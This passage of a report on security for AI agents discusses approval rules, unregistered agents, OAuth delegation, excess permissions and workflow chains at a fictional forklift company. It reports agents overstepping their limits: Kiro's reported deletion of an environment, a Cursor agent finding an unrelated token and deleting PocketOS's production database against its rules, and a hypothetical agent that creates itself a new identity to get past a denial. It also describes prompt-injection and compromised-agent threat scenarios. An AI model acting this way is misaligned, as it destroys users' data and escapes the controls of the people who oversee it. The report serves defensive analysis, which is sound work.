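Code review before merging is another example. Developers propose changes to shared code in a pull request, and the repository that stores the code can require someone else's approval before accepting one. An unknown agent working under a developer's account is subject to the same requirement as the developer.

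A delay before deletion also applies to everyone, but it is weaker than an approval. If the company's document archive keeps deleted files for 30 days and notifies the archive's manager, she can cancel a deletion. If she is on holiday, the files disappear on day 31 without anyone's approval. For logs and audit records, the guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommends that the system should hold a deletion request until a person has reviewed and approved it.

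A rule in the system that an agent acts on has to work as intended. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on an ABC News report about an AI assistant that had reserved gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant had also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the assistant could not undo. The gym almost certainly did not have the assistant in a register, so it could only have applied its time limit in its booking system, where the limit failed.

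### Where the claim holds

The table brings the five enforcement points together, with Joan's agent as the test.

| Enforcement point | Does the rule need the agent to be known? | Would Joan's agent meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own program | No, but whoever runs the agent controls the rule | No, because she turned it off |
| Tool gateway | In practice yes, because somebody has to connect the agent to the gateway | No |
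| Sign-in service | Yes for rules about agent identities, no for rules about users or applications | Yes for mail, no for the database |
| Workflow platform | Yes if the rule singles out agents, no if every run has to wait | Only if every run has to wait |
| System acted upon | No, if the rule depends on the action | Yes, wherever such a rule exists |

The managers' claim is therefore true of rules that name an agent and of rules on a route the agent doesn't use. It is false of rules that depend only on the action, if the agent can't reach the same result by another route.

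The Australian Signals Directorate recommends denying access to any agent or cryptographic key that is not in a trusted registry. If every system did this, unknown agents would be locked out without an approval step, unless they used borrowed credentials. The forklift company's database would still let Joan's agent in, because the service account it uses would be on the database's list of valid accounts.

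One reason a company doesn't put every rule in the system an agent acts on is that the system usually can't tell agents from people, so it has to hold everyone's requests. Suppose staff and programs at the forklift company change 400 customer records a day, and registered agents make 20 of those changes. At two minutes per approval, a rule tied to agents takes 40 minutes a day, while a rule on every change takes more than 13 hours. Second signatures are practical for payments because large payments are rare.

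### What the approver can't see

Colin Marsh works in the forklift company's accounts department, and an agent that Ruth hasn't found prepares supplier payments under his user account. The agent reads an email in which a supplier of hydraulic parts gives new bank details, and it prepares a payment of £7,200 to the new bank account. The payment system holds the payment and sends it to Anita Rowe for the second signature.

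Anita sees Colin's name, the supplier and the amount. She knows that Colin always phones a supplier whose bank details have changed, because fraudsters often send emails announcing such changes. So she assumes that he has phoned, and signs. If the screen had named an agent, she would probably have asked whether anybody had spoken to the supplier. The rule worked as designed, but only one person looked at the payment instead of the two the company intended.

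Code review has the same problem. A reviewer who sees a colleague's name on a pull request will tend to assume the colleague has read the code. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells a code-scanning tool. 96% said they did not trust AI-written code to be functionally correct, but only 48% said they always checked it before committing it. If those answers are roughly right, the reviewer's assumption will often be wrong.

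The Australian Signals Directorate makes a similar point about logs. In one of its scenarios, an attacker takes over a procurement agent, and the records of its later actions look legitimate because they carry a trusted agent's identity. According to the article in The Hacker News, access controls raise no alert in such cases because the credentials are valid. Both arguments are based on how the systems work, and neither source measures how much less often approvers catch errors when they don't know an agent is asking.

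Anita's check would be stronger if it didn't depend on who was asking. The payment system could block payments to a changed bank account until somebody recorded the date of a phone call to the supplier and the name of the person who answered. Colin would need to make that call whether he or his agent prepared the payment.

### Who receives the request

An approval request can also reach the wrong person. Suppose the contract system asks a customer's account manager to confirm any discount above 10%. If an agent uses that manager's login, the request goes to the person whose work the agent is doing. She is the one approver who knows an agent is involved, which is useful, but she may be inclined to agree with it, and nobody else reviews the discount.

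Under GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, a developer who asks GitHub's Copilot agent for a change can't give the required approval for it, so another reviewer must. GitHub can enforce this because its records link the change to that developer. If GitHub doesn't recognise an agent, that link may be missing, and GitHub would then have no basis for ruling out the agent's own user as a reviewer.

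With a service account, the request goes to the account's recorded owner. At the forklift company that is somebody in sales operations, who would see the billing program's name and think of invoices. How the approver replies matters too. Joan's agent can read and send her mail, so an emailed approval doesn't prove that Joan agreed. A code from her phone would be better evidence, because the agent doesn't have her phone.

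The reviewer may not be a person. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), a repository's administrators can let Copilot's approval count towards the required number. The setting is off by default. If it is on and the repository requires one approval, Copilot could approve an unknown agent's change without any person having read it. So when Ruth checks that a repository requires approval, she also has to check whose approval counts.

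### Approvals that outlive their reason

The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, published in May 2026, warns about systems that check permissions only when an agent starts, instead of at every request. An attacker can then exploit what the guidance calls a stale "allow" decision. In its hypothetical example, a company uses an agent to sort customer support requests and adds a scheduling component from another supplier, with broad access from the start. An attacker takes over the component. Because the agent still relies on its stored permissions, the attacker can use account-management functions that should have required a fresh check each time. From there the attacker reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds.

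The number of changes an agent can make after losing permission depends on how long each access decision lasts. Microsoft's Conditional Access checks access when the sign-in service issues or refreshes a token, although some systems can react sooner to particular events. Suppose that tokens last eight hours, an agent makes 20 changes an hour, and the company withdraws its permission at a random moment in a token's life. On average, the agent will continue for four hours and make 80 more changes. With one-hour tokens, it will continue for 30 minutes and make 10. If the database checks permission at every request, the agent can make no more changes. The guidance recommends checking every request, with one central service making the decisions.

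Those figures assume that somebody withdraws the permission, which is unlikely for an agent nobody knows about. The billing program still needs the service account, so each yearly review confirms it. Joan's agent therefore keeps its access, although no reviewer has ever considered the agent. Shorter-lived tokens wouldn't help, because the password still works and the company has never decided to disable it.

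Stale approvals are easier to avoid when the system ties each approval to a specific piece of work. GitHub cancels an approval, whether from a person or Copilot, when somebody adds new code to the pull request, so the approval covers only the code the reviewer saw. The company's payment system could similarly cancel Anita's signature if the amount or the bank account changed after she signed.

### Forty operations

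Ruth now wants a figure for the whole company. She lists 40 operations that could do serious harm, such as paying a supplier, changing a customer's bank details or publishing new code, and sorts them by the rule that applies to each one. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Where the approval rule is | Operations | Does a registered agent meet it? | Does an unknown agent meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
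| Rules tied to registered agents | 25 | Yes | No |
| Rules in the system acted upon | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| No rule | 5 | No | No |
| **Operations with approval** | **40 in all** | **35 (87.5%)** | **10 (25%)** |

An unknown agent with the necessary access can carry out 30 of the 40 operations without approval, compared with 5 for a registered agent. The company therefore requires approval for 87.5% of its high-impact operations only when the agent is registered.

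If s is the share of the company's agents that are registered, and if every agent could perform all 40 operations, the average share of operations that need approval would be

0.25 + 0.625 × s

If Ruth registers all 85 agents she has found and the true total is 160, s is about 0.53 and the average is about 58%. Each further 10% of the agents she finds and registers adds about 6 percentage points. An agent counts as registered only if its calls also go through the gateway, so adding Joan's agent to the list while it still uses the service account's password would not change the average.

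Moving rules helps more quickly. If the company rewrote 15 of the 25 agent rules to apply to the action in the target system, an unknown agent would need approval for 25 operations (62.5%), even if Ruth had not found it. The company would have to choose operations that people rarely perform, for the reason already given.

Averages can also hide an agent that meets no approval rules. Of the 40 operations, Joan's agent has access to four: changing a renewal date, changing a customer's bank details, emailing customers and deleting mail in bulk. The first three have approval rules that apply only to registered agents, and the fourth has none. Joan's agent would need approval for those three if the company had registered it and connected it to the gateway, but it currently needs approval for none. An agent like Colin's, which works in the payment system, would meet fewer approval rules than a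 registered agent but would still need the second signature.

If three of the ten surviving rules send the request to the person whose account the agent is using, an independent person decides on only seven operations, or 17.5% of the total. Ruth can find these cases by checking who would receive a request from each account under each rule.

### The Kiro outage at Amazon Web Services

The best-known case of an agent acting without a second person's approval is an AWS interruption in December 2025. The Financial Times reported it in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, and The Decoder summarised the report in *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Amazon published a reply the next day, and the two accounts agree on more than the dispute suggests.

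| Point | Financial Times, as summarised by The Decoder | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What failed | A customer-facing system, for 13 hours | AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking costs, in one of 39 regions; "brief" |
| What Kiro did | Chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | Neither confirmed nor denied |
| Permissions | AI tools had the same permissions as the engineer using them | The engineer's role had broader permissions than expected |
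| Second approval | The engineers didn't need one, although AWS normally requires it | Has since made peer review mandatory for production access |
| Cause | A senior employee called the outages foreseeable after engineers let the agent work without intervention | User error through misconfigured access controls, not AI |
| Second outage | One involving Amazon Q Developer, another AI tool | The claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false" |

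Amazon addressed the permissions in its statement to The Stack, but TechTarget pointed out that it had not addressed the deletion. The Decoder also reports an earlier, narrower reply about the second outage, in which Amazon said the incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". The report and Amazon's reply about permissions are compatible, since both imply that Kiro could do whatever the engineer's role allowed and that the role allowed too much. Amazon's further safeguards included staff training, according to The Decoder.

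The dispute is largely about what to call the cause. Amazon says a misconfigured role could cause the same trouble with any developer tool or with a manual action. That is true, but a person with the power to delete an environment seldom does so to solve a small problem. The Financial Times's sources say the agent did, and Amazon has left the point open. Kiro asks for approval by default, and it is unclear from either account whether the engineer approved the action or somebody had configured the tool to proceed without asking.

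AWS makes Kiro and its engineers used it openly, so the outage shows only that a known agent can act without approval, not what happens when a security team doesn't know about an agent. In Ruth's terms, the operation was one of the five that nothing guards, at least for that engineer's role.

Amazon's defence also supports putting approval rules in the system acted upon. If any tool could have caused the outage, approval should not depend on the tool. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, similarly told TechTarget that such access probably needed peer review, "AI or not". Mandatory peer review for production access sounds like a rule of this kind, and could in principle catch an unknown agent too. But The Stack noted that Amazon hadn't said who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers an agent's access. If a colleague approves the engineer's access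 once and Kiro then works under it all afternoon, that approval doesn't cover what Kiro does after its first command.

By Amazon's account, no approval rule for agents could have prevented a later incident on its retail website. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the site had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026. An internal document obtained by CNBC promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools, and said that AWS was not involved. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that the cause was an engineer following inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. On that account the agent changed nothing itself, so a gateway would have had no change to hold. Only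 a rule on the engineer's own change could have required a second person's approval.

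## Tracing the permissions an agent takes from accounts

The 58% average is based on the assumption that every agent could perform all 40 operations on Ruth's list, but an agent can perform only those that its credentials allow. To trace an agent's access, Ruth lists every credential it can use, looks up what each account may do, and combines the results.

A coding agent that can open every file in a developer's home folder can also use any password or key in those files. These are easy to miss, but they belong on the list of the agent's credentials along with the ones somebody gave it. Logs of past activity can't replace the list, because the agent may have permissions it hasn't used yet.

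### Five routes to a permission

Apart from OAuth grants like Joan's, agents mostly pick up permissions by five routes.

| Route | Who granted the right, and for what | Name in the log |
|---|---|---|
| The user's signed-in session | The IT department, for the employee's job | The employee |
| A key in a file or in settings | Whoever created the key, often for one script | The key's owner, sometimes the key's label |
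| A service account built for another job | The team that runs the original program | The service account |
| A role attached to the machine | A cloud administrator, for the program that first ran there | The role, usually with the machine |
| A shared account on an automation platform | Whoever first connected the platform | The shared account |

A session is the easiest form of access for an agent to pick up. When Colin signs in to the payment system, his browser receives a cookie, a short piece of data that the system accepts instead of his password until the session ends. His agent works in the same browser, so its requests carry the same cookie. A code from his phone doesn't stop the agent, because he entered it before the agent started. The log lists the payments the agent prepares under Colin's name, and only an odd detail, such as 30 payments in one minute, would suggest that he didn't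 prepare them himself.

Keys in files often allow far more than their intended job requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that uses one of GitHub's older personal access tokens. With the permission that covers repositories, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can reach. If the user can reach 25 repositories, the token allows about 1,000 combinations of tool and repository (40 × 25). Summarising the open issues in one repository requires only two of them, both read-only. GitHub also offers narrower tokens, but a user who expects to need code changes later, for example to repair a failing build, will probably choose the broad token from the start.

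People are tempted to use a service account when their own account gets in the way, as Joan's did. The Cloud Security Alliance survey found that agents commonly use service accounts, but Aembit, an identity security company with an interest in the results, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

Roles attached to machines are harder to spot. When a company rents a cloud server, an administrator can attach a role to it, which is a set of permissions that programs on the server can use. A program can get temporary credentials from a service on the machine without a password. If a developer starts an agent on the server that makes the forklift company's backups, the agent can read whatever the backup program can read, even though no key appears in the agent's settings.

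Some roles can also change permissions. Dern (2025), in *AI Agents*, an article from the vendor Oasis Security, describes a hypothetical agent that shuts down idle cloud servers to save money. Its developers accidentally let it edit access rules. When it lacks permission to shut down a server, it creates a new identity that has the permission and continues. Any role that can edit access rules would allow this. For such a role, Ruth has to count the permissions the agent could grant itself as well as those it already has.

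When one person connects a database to an automation platform, colleagues who build workflows there can use the same connection. Wing Security's article in The Hacker News gives the example of John, a new employee with deliberately limited access, who asks a shared marketing agent to analyse why customers leave. The agent has broad access because it serves several roles. It answers with details of individual customers that John could not open himself, and the log records the activity under the agent's identity instead of his.

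After combining the lists, Ruth should also check which permissions occur together. Parkinson and colleagues repeat a warning against giving one agent private data, content from strangers and a way to send information out, because a stranger could then hide instructions that make the agent send out the data. They cite a report that an instruction in a public repository led an agent to publish its user's private repositories. Joan's agent has all three kinds of access. It reads strangers' mail and can look up 18,000 customers and send messages as Joan. Ruth would miss this if she reviewed the mail connection and the database account separately.

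### What an agent can do under each arrangement

All five routes are normally forms of impersonation, because the system acted upon sees an identity that belongs to another person, program or machine. A company can instead give the agent an account of its own, or have it act for a user through delegation. The rules are:

Impersonation: access = A

Own identity: access = G

Well-built delegation: access = U ∩ G ∩ T

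A is the set of rights the borrowed account has, G is the set the company has granted to the agent itself, U is the set held by the user making the request, and T is the set the task needs. The symbol ∩ means that only rights found in all the sets count.

An agent that impersonates an account with a password or an unrestricted key gets everything in A. A company can limit this access by issuing a token that covers only some of the account's rights or expires soon, but the system the agent acts on still can't detect that an agent is using the token. An agent with its own identity has the same rights no matter who asks, so John's problem can still arise if G includes data that John isn't allowed to see.

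Delegation has the strictest rule, but someone has to keep all three sets accurate, and many systems can't express T. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that OAuth permissions cover kinds of operation rather than the particular operation a user's task requires. For instance, a token can allow its holder to send mail but can't limit the holder to one reply to one customer. Joan's mail grant is delegation, but nothing in the token describes renewals, so the agent gets almost all of Joan's permissions in her mailbox.

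### Recording two identities in one token

For delegation to work, the system the agent acts on has to receive both the user's identity and the agent's. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, is the standard that makes this possible. Suppose Priya Nair, who sells forklift leases, asks her company's sales assistant a question it can answer only from the company's database.

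1. Priya signs in, and the assistant receives a token that identifies her.
2. The assistant sends the sign-in service Priya's token and a second token that identifies itself. It can also name the system it wants to use and the rights it wants there.
3. The sign-in service checks both tokens against its rules. Priya's token can include a field, "may_act", that names who may act for her.
4. The sign-in service issues a new token for the database, with Priya as the subject and the assistant in a field called "act".
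5. The database reads both names and can apply the limits of both.

The exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so if the company cancels Priya's original token, the new one may keep working until it expires. A short lifetime limits that period, and in one of the standard's examples the new token expires after a minute.

The standard makes the token that identifies the assistant optional. If the assistant sends only Priya's token, the sign-in service can't issue a delegated one, and the token that reaches the database identifies only Priya. A company can therefore follow the standard and still lose track of the agent. The standard also doesn't limit the new token's rights to the overlap between U, G and T. The sign-in service's own policy sets those rights, so a service that copied all of Priya's rights into the new token would still comply.

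If the sales assistant passes the question to a second agent, the new token can list both agents, one inside the other. When deciding on access, the database must consider only Priya and the agent making the request, so it can't refuse the request because of the earlier agent. That agent's name is included so that an investigator can read it afterwards.

The "act" field can also name an agent without identifying it as one. According to McGuinness's *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (2026), an individual proposal that is not yet a standard, existing specifications have no consistent way to classify the acting party.

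Token exchange helps with logs as well as access. Microsoft advises companies to log the agent's identity, the role it used, the user it acted for and an identifier that links each step to the next. It warns that unless a company clearly decides whose identity an agent uses, a log may show which tool ran but not who authorised it. Agents unknown to security teams mostly have neither token exchange nor these logs. Joan's agent, for example, uses a borrowed password.

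### The sales assistant's 46 rights

The company built its sales assistant before anyone there had heard of token exchange. Salespeople ask it about customers in a chat window, and it needs to read three database tables: customers, contracts and available trucks. The employee who built it used an account the finance department had set up for monthly reports, which can read 40 tables and write to six of them.

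If each table the account can read or write counts as one right, the assistant has 46 rights and needs three. The other 43 (93%), of which 37 are to read and six to write, are access beyond intent.

Priya's own account lets her read five tables, including the three that the assistant needs, but through the assistant she can reach 40. She may therefore see data she isn't entitled to without looking for it. If she asks why the Leeds depot is over budget, the model may read the payroll table and include a colleague's salary in its answer. Ben Okafor, a trainee, can also reach 40 tables through the assistant, although he is entitled to only two, one of which the assistant needs.

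The table compares the reporting account with the two alternatives.

| How the assistant signs in | Its rights | Beyond intent | Tables Priya can read through it | Tables Ben can read through it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting account | 46 | 43 | 40 | 40 |
| Its own account, limited to three tables | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Delegation from whoever asks | 3 at most | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Giving the assistant its own account removes all 43 surplus rights, which is most of the benefit for much less work than delegation. Ben can still use the assistant to read two tables that his own account doesn't cover, which delegation would prevent. Priya can't use it to read the other two tables she is entitled to, which is correct because nobody meant the assistant to read them.

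These results depend on narrow lists of rights. Suppose the company set up delegation but gave the assistant's own identity all 46 rights to save time, and set no limit for the task. If Priya asked a question, the assistant could read her five tables, two more than it needs. If a database administrator with every right asked one, the assistant would again have all 46 rights, 43 more than it needs.

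The number of tables an agent can read also doesn't show how many records it can read. If Priya may see only her own 60 customers, reading the customer table through the assistant's own account would show her all 18,000. Delegation, in which the assistant uses Priya's permissions, prevents this only if the database applies her limit to individual records.

An agent's answers can also reach people who didn't ask. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes a finance chief who has an agent answer questions in a chat channel. The agent can read salaries because the finance chief can, and it may post them where others see them. OAuth is designed for one user at a time, and according to the paper, agents have no standard way to use only the permissions that everyone in a channel shares. Even with delegation, if Priya questioned the sales assistant in a channel that Ben follows, he could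 read data from two tables closed to him.

### Permissions that people leave idle

Some people think personal agents add little risk, because the company already trusts their users with the same rights. Others argue that a user like Colin exercises only a few of those rights, while his agent may use any of them. ITPro's *How can IT leaders tackle shadow agentic AI threats?* goes further, claiming that agents "can, and do, use all" the permissions they inherit.

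The figure behind this claim comes from research that two companies published in separate versions, Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) and Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026). The companies analysed 3.6 billion permissions belonging to 2.4 million workers and checked which ones the workers used over 90 days. They defined a permission as one type of action on one type of resource, so a worker who opened a single sales record counted as having fully used the permission to read sales records. An earlier edition from Oso gives the example of a manager who viewed 15 of 500 sales opportunities and edited three. She had used two of her eight permissions, or 25%, but opened only 3% of the records. The research also counted records, and found that workers opened 9% of the sensitive data they could reach.

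The two versions explain the 96% differently. Oso's main figure is that workers used 4% of the permissions they had. Cyera writes that only 4 in 100 workers did anything in most applications, and those who did used 17% of their permissions. If all workers had the same number of permissions, overall use would be about 0.7% (0.04 × 0.17), not 4%. To reach 4%, the active workers would need about six times as many permissions as the average worker. Neither company explains the difference.

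The 17% figure is more relevant to personal agents, because few people set up an agent for an application they never open. At that rate, active users leave about five permissions idle for every one they use (83 / 17). An idle permission can still be necessary, though. For example, a deputy who can approve payments when the manager is ill may go 90 days without approving any.

Both companies sell products that deal with excess permissions, so a high figure helps their sales. Oso also acknowledges that its sample comes from companies that already pay for tools to manage access and data risk, and these companies may not be typical.

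Independent researchers have measured programs instead of employees. In *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) examined 789 open-source applications for Amazon's cloud, each consisting of small programs that run on demand, and compared the permissions in each application's settings with the ones its code needed. Developers had granted too many in 47.7% of the applications. Applications had an average of 418.75 permissions and needed 1.55, but more than half had no excess, so the average mostly reflects those where developers had used a wildcard, a symbol that grants many actions at once. The excess was much larger where all of an application's programs shared one set of permissions than where each program had its own. In 18.8% of applications, the unnecessary permissions included some that could help an attacker gain more, the danger in Dern's story.

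Parkinson and colleagues also cite two other findings of excess permissions. An academic study found that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more privileges than they needed, and a 2023 analysis by Microsoft, which sells security software, found that identities in its data used 1% of their cloud permissions. These results matter most for agents that use a service account or a machine's role. They don't confirm the 96% figure for employees, because programs and people get their permissions in different ways.

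The 96% doesn't measure how often agents use idle permissions. Oso compares workers, who opened 9% of the records they could reach, with an agent that opens 100% in seconds, but it labels this comparison illustrative. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) provides some experimental evidence. It gave agents a choice between tools of different power when a less powerful one was enough. According to Parkinson and colleagues, 6 of the 11 models chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of the 544 scenarios. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) notes that they did so more often after a temporary failure. All the tools were simulated, and each scenario offered only a few that could do the job. Extra training also significantly reduced the behaviour in the first study. The results contradict ITPro's "all", but they show that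 agents often use power they don't need.

Even a much lower rate would add up, because agents act so often. If Joan's agent took 300 actions every Monday and one in every 1,000 used a right it didn't need, that would happen about 15 times in 50 weeks. Nobody has measured the real rate in companies' systems. A personal agent can do no more than the employee's account allows, but it is probably more likely than the employee to use rights it doesn't need, especially after an error, when an employee might stop and ask somebody.

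### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, a coding agent used an idle permission to delete the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations and payments. PocketOS founder Jer Crane and Railway, the company that hosted the database, both published accounts of the incident.

According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, it hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. With that token, it sent Railway a single request, which deleted the production database within nine seconds.

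Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for the company's services, and he did not know that it could also delete storage. Nobody gave the token to the agent. Crane and Abdelwahab, a Railway employee who wrote *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agree that the agent found it on the user's machine. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, nevertheless described a customer's AI as having been "granted" a token with full permissions, in a statement quoted in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026). To Railway, the agent's request looked like one from any customer's deployment script.

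Railway's system didn't ask for confirmation. If Crane had deleted the volume on Railway's website, he would have had 48 hours to undo it, but the API deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API. According to Crane, Cursor's instructions and the project's own rules told the agent not to run destructive commands unless the user asked. He doesn't mention Cursor requesting approval before the deletion. When Crane later asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken. He calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can write a plausible explanation of almost anything.

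The two accounts differ on the token and the backups.

| Point | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on tokens | Every token could do everything | Narrower tokens existed, but the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious |
| Backups | Deleted with the volume; the latest usable copy was three months old | Appeared unavailable after the deletion; Railway also keeps copies elsewhere |
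| Recovery | No answer after more than 30 hours | Within 30 minutes of Cooper speaking to Crane |

The recovery times do not conflict, because Crane wrote his post before he spoke to Cooper. Crane later confirmed that Railway had restored the data. Until then, PocketOS had been working from the three-month-old copy, and Crane spent a day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

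Each side is partly right about the token. Railway lets customers limit a token to one workspace, one project or one environment, such as staging, but Crane's token covered his whole account, the widest scope available. A token limited to staging would presumably have stopped the agent. However, these limits don't restrict which actions a token can perform within its scope. Only Railway's OAuth connections, which are for outside applications, offer more detailed permissions. If Crane had needed to manage web addresses in production, even the narrowest token that Railway describes might have been able to delete the production volume.

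PocketOS had chosen to use Cursor, so the company knew about the agent. But Crane didn't know how much his token allowed, and a list of the credentials he had deliberately given Cursor would not have included that token. The agent had no access that Crane lacked. He could have deleted the database with the same token, but he had only ever meant to use it for web addresses.

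## Tracing access through connected workflows

The PocketOS agent used a token it had found to delete a database. An agent can also trigger an action it has no credential for, as Joan's agent does when its date changes set off invoices. Ruth's credential lists don't cover these indirect actions, so she also has to trace what each agent's actions trigger.

### How one step starts the next

Hannah Doyle runs the forklift company's support desk, where an agent sorts complaints about the online customer portal. The agent can post in the staff chat and edit support tickets. Two years ago a developer, Tom Reed, built a workflow that runs whenever somebody marks a ticket as fixed. The workflow notes the repair in the customer's record and then starts a deployment job, an automated task that copies the newest version of the portal into production storage, where the live website keeps its files.

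If the agent mistakenly marks a ticket as fixed, customers may get unfinished code, even though the agent has no permission in the customer database or production storage. Tom saved a connection to the database when he built the workflow, and the automation platform uses that stored credential on every run. The deployment job has its own service account. Each system checks the credential it receives, but none checks whether the person or program that started the chain could have taken the same action directly.

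Workflows are designed to let people take actions that their own permissions don't allow. Hannah's staff can publish a repair without having access to production storage, which is safer than giving them all that access. When Tom built the workflow, only five people could edit tickets, and he was happy for all five to publish. Nobody reconsidered this when the agent was also allowed to edit tickets. The problem is hard to spot in the logs because the ticket system records the agent's name, the database records Tom's, and the storage system records a service account. Ruth has to match the times to connect the three entries.

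OAuth grants create similar links between companies. If an employee connects a supplier's application to the forklift company's mail, the supplier holds the token on its servers and controls when it is used. The forklift company can see the resulting requests but not what started them. Anyone who gains control of the supplier's servers can use the token too.

### The confused deputy

The underlying problem is much older than AI agents. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operating system allowed it to write to any file there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the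 operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

The compiler had applied its own authority to a file name supplied by the user. Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence for its own directory, and could not specify which one to use for a particular file.

Tom's workflow has the same weakness. It finds the customer's record using the customer number in the ticket, which anyone who can edit the ticket can change. The stored connection can update all 18,000 records. If the agent copies the wrong number into a ticket, the workflow will update the wrong customer's record, and the database will receive a valid request from Tom's account.

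Hardy pointed out that with a list of forbidden names, somebody would have to extend the list every time a new sensitive file appeared. Tymshare instead let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use for each request. That worked for the billing file, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities. The last time Hardy wrote down the rules for opening a file, they contained fourteen logical operators.

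He preferred capabilities, references that identify an object and authorise its use. A user who couldn't write to the billing file would have no capability for it to give the compiler, so the mistake couldn't occur. In Tom's workflow, a ticket would carry a token for one customer's record instead of a number. A simpler approximation is to identify the customer by the login that opened the ticket, which neither the staff nor the agent can edit. The agent could still cause an unwanted update, but only to the record of the customer who complained.

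### Agents that call other agents

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners use Hardy's term in their guidance on agents. In their hypothetical example, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks its permissions only at deployment. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool that has few permissions of its own. Because the procurement agent acts on what the tool returns, the attacker can change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert.

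In a second example, which involves no stolen access, an agent that installs software updates can write to every part of the file system. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. Unlike a compiler that accepts only a file name, an agent accepts instructions in ordinary language, so a user can ask it for almost anything its permissions cover.

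When one agent calls another, each can influence the other. If Hannah's agent asks a billing agent for a refund, it can cause the billing agent to act, and the billing agent's reply can cause Hannah's agent to act. The guidance warns about this second effect, because an attacker who compromises agent B can also affect agent A if A fully trusts B. Mistakes spread the same way, since an agent may accept an invented figure from another agent as true.

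### Drawing the access graph

Ruth can trace all these links on one drawing, known as a graph.

1. She draws a point for every agent, account, workflow, job and system.
2. She draws an arrow from one point to another wherever the first can use, start, instruct or act as the second.
3. She labels each arrow that depends on a permission with that permission.
4. Starting at the agent, she follows every arrow and marks the points she arrives at. She repeats this from each newly marked point until she finds no new ones.

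If R(a) is the set of marked points for agent a, including a itself, then

reachable access of a = all permissions on arrows that leave a point in R(a)

The search finishes quickly even for a large company because it follows each arrow only once. Hannah's agent has six arrows. For each one, the table also gives the number of permissions the agent would still reach if Ruth cut only that arrow.

| Arrow | What it allows | Permissions left if cut | What stops working |
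|---|---|---|---|
| Agent → chat | Post messages | 4 | The agent's messages |
| Agent → tickets | Edit tickets | 1 | The agent's sorting of complaints |
| Tickets → workflow | Nothing in itself; an edit starts the workflow | 2 | Automatic updates and publishing |
| Workflow → customer database | Update customer records | 4 | Automatic notes in customer records |
| Workflow → deployment job | Start the job | 3 | Automatic publishing |
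| Deployment job → production storage | Write to production storage | 4 | All publishing of the portal |

The agent has two direct permissions and reaches five. The arrow from tickets to the workflow connects the two groups but isn't a permission, so a review of anyone's access rights wouldn't show it.

This is also the best arrow to cut. Removing it takes away all three permissions that Hannah never meant the agent to have and leaves the two it needs. Cutting the agent off from tickets would leave it fewer permissions but also little purpose. Cutting the last arrow would stop the developers from publishing anything, and the agent could still change customer records. If Tom replaces the automatic start with a button that only Hannah's staff can press, and they mark 40 tickets as fixed each month, the extra step takes them about 20 minutes a month, at half a minute per ticket.

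Tom could instead make the workflow ignore edits from the agent's account. This would add no work for the staff, but like any rule that names an agent, it would miss an unknown agent using an employee's login. Requiring employees to approve by pressing a button in a separate system and entering a code from their phone would stop that agent too.

One cut may not be enough if a second route leads to the deployment job. Suppose Ruth later learns that a message beginning with "publish" in the developers' channel also starts the job. Hannah's agent can post there, so it could still change the live portal after the cut. Tom would then have to change both triggers to confine the agent to its two intended permissions.

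### What the graph misses

Some arrows work only under certain conditions. Tom's workflow runs only when a ticket's status changes to "fixed", but this offers no protection because the agent can set the status itself. If the workflow also required the customer to confirm the repair on the portal, the agent couldn't start it alone. Ruth therefore has to check who can make each condition true. The graph also shows the agent with every permission the workflow has, although the agent can only trigger the steps Tom wrote. For these reasons, the graph usually overstates access through ordinary workflows. It overstates access less when the next point is another agent, which may do whatever it is asked.

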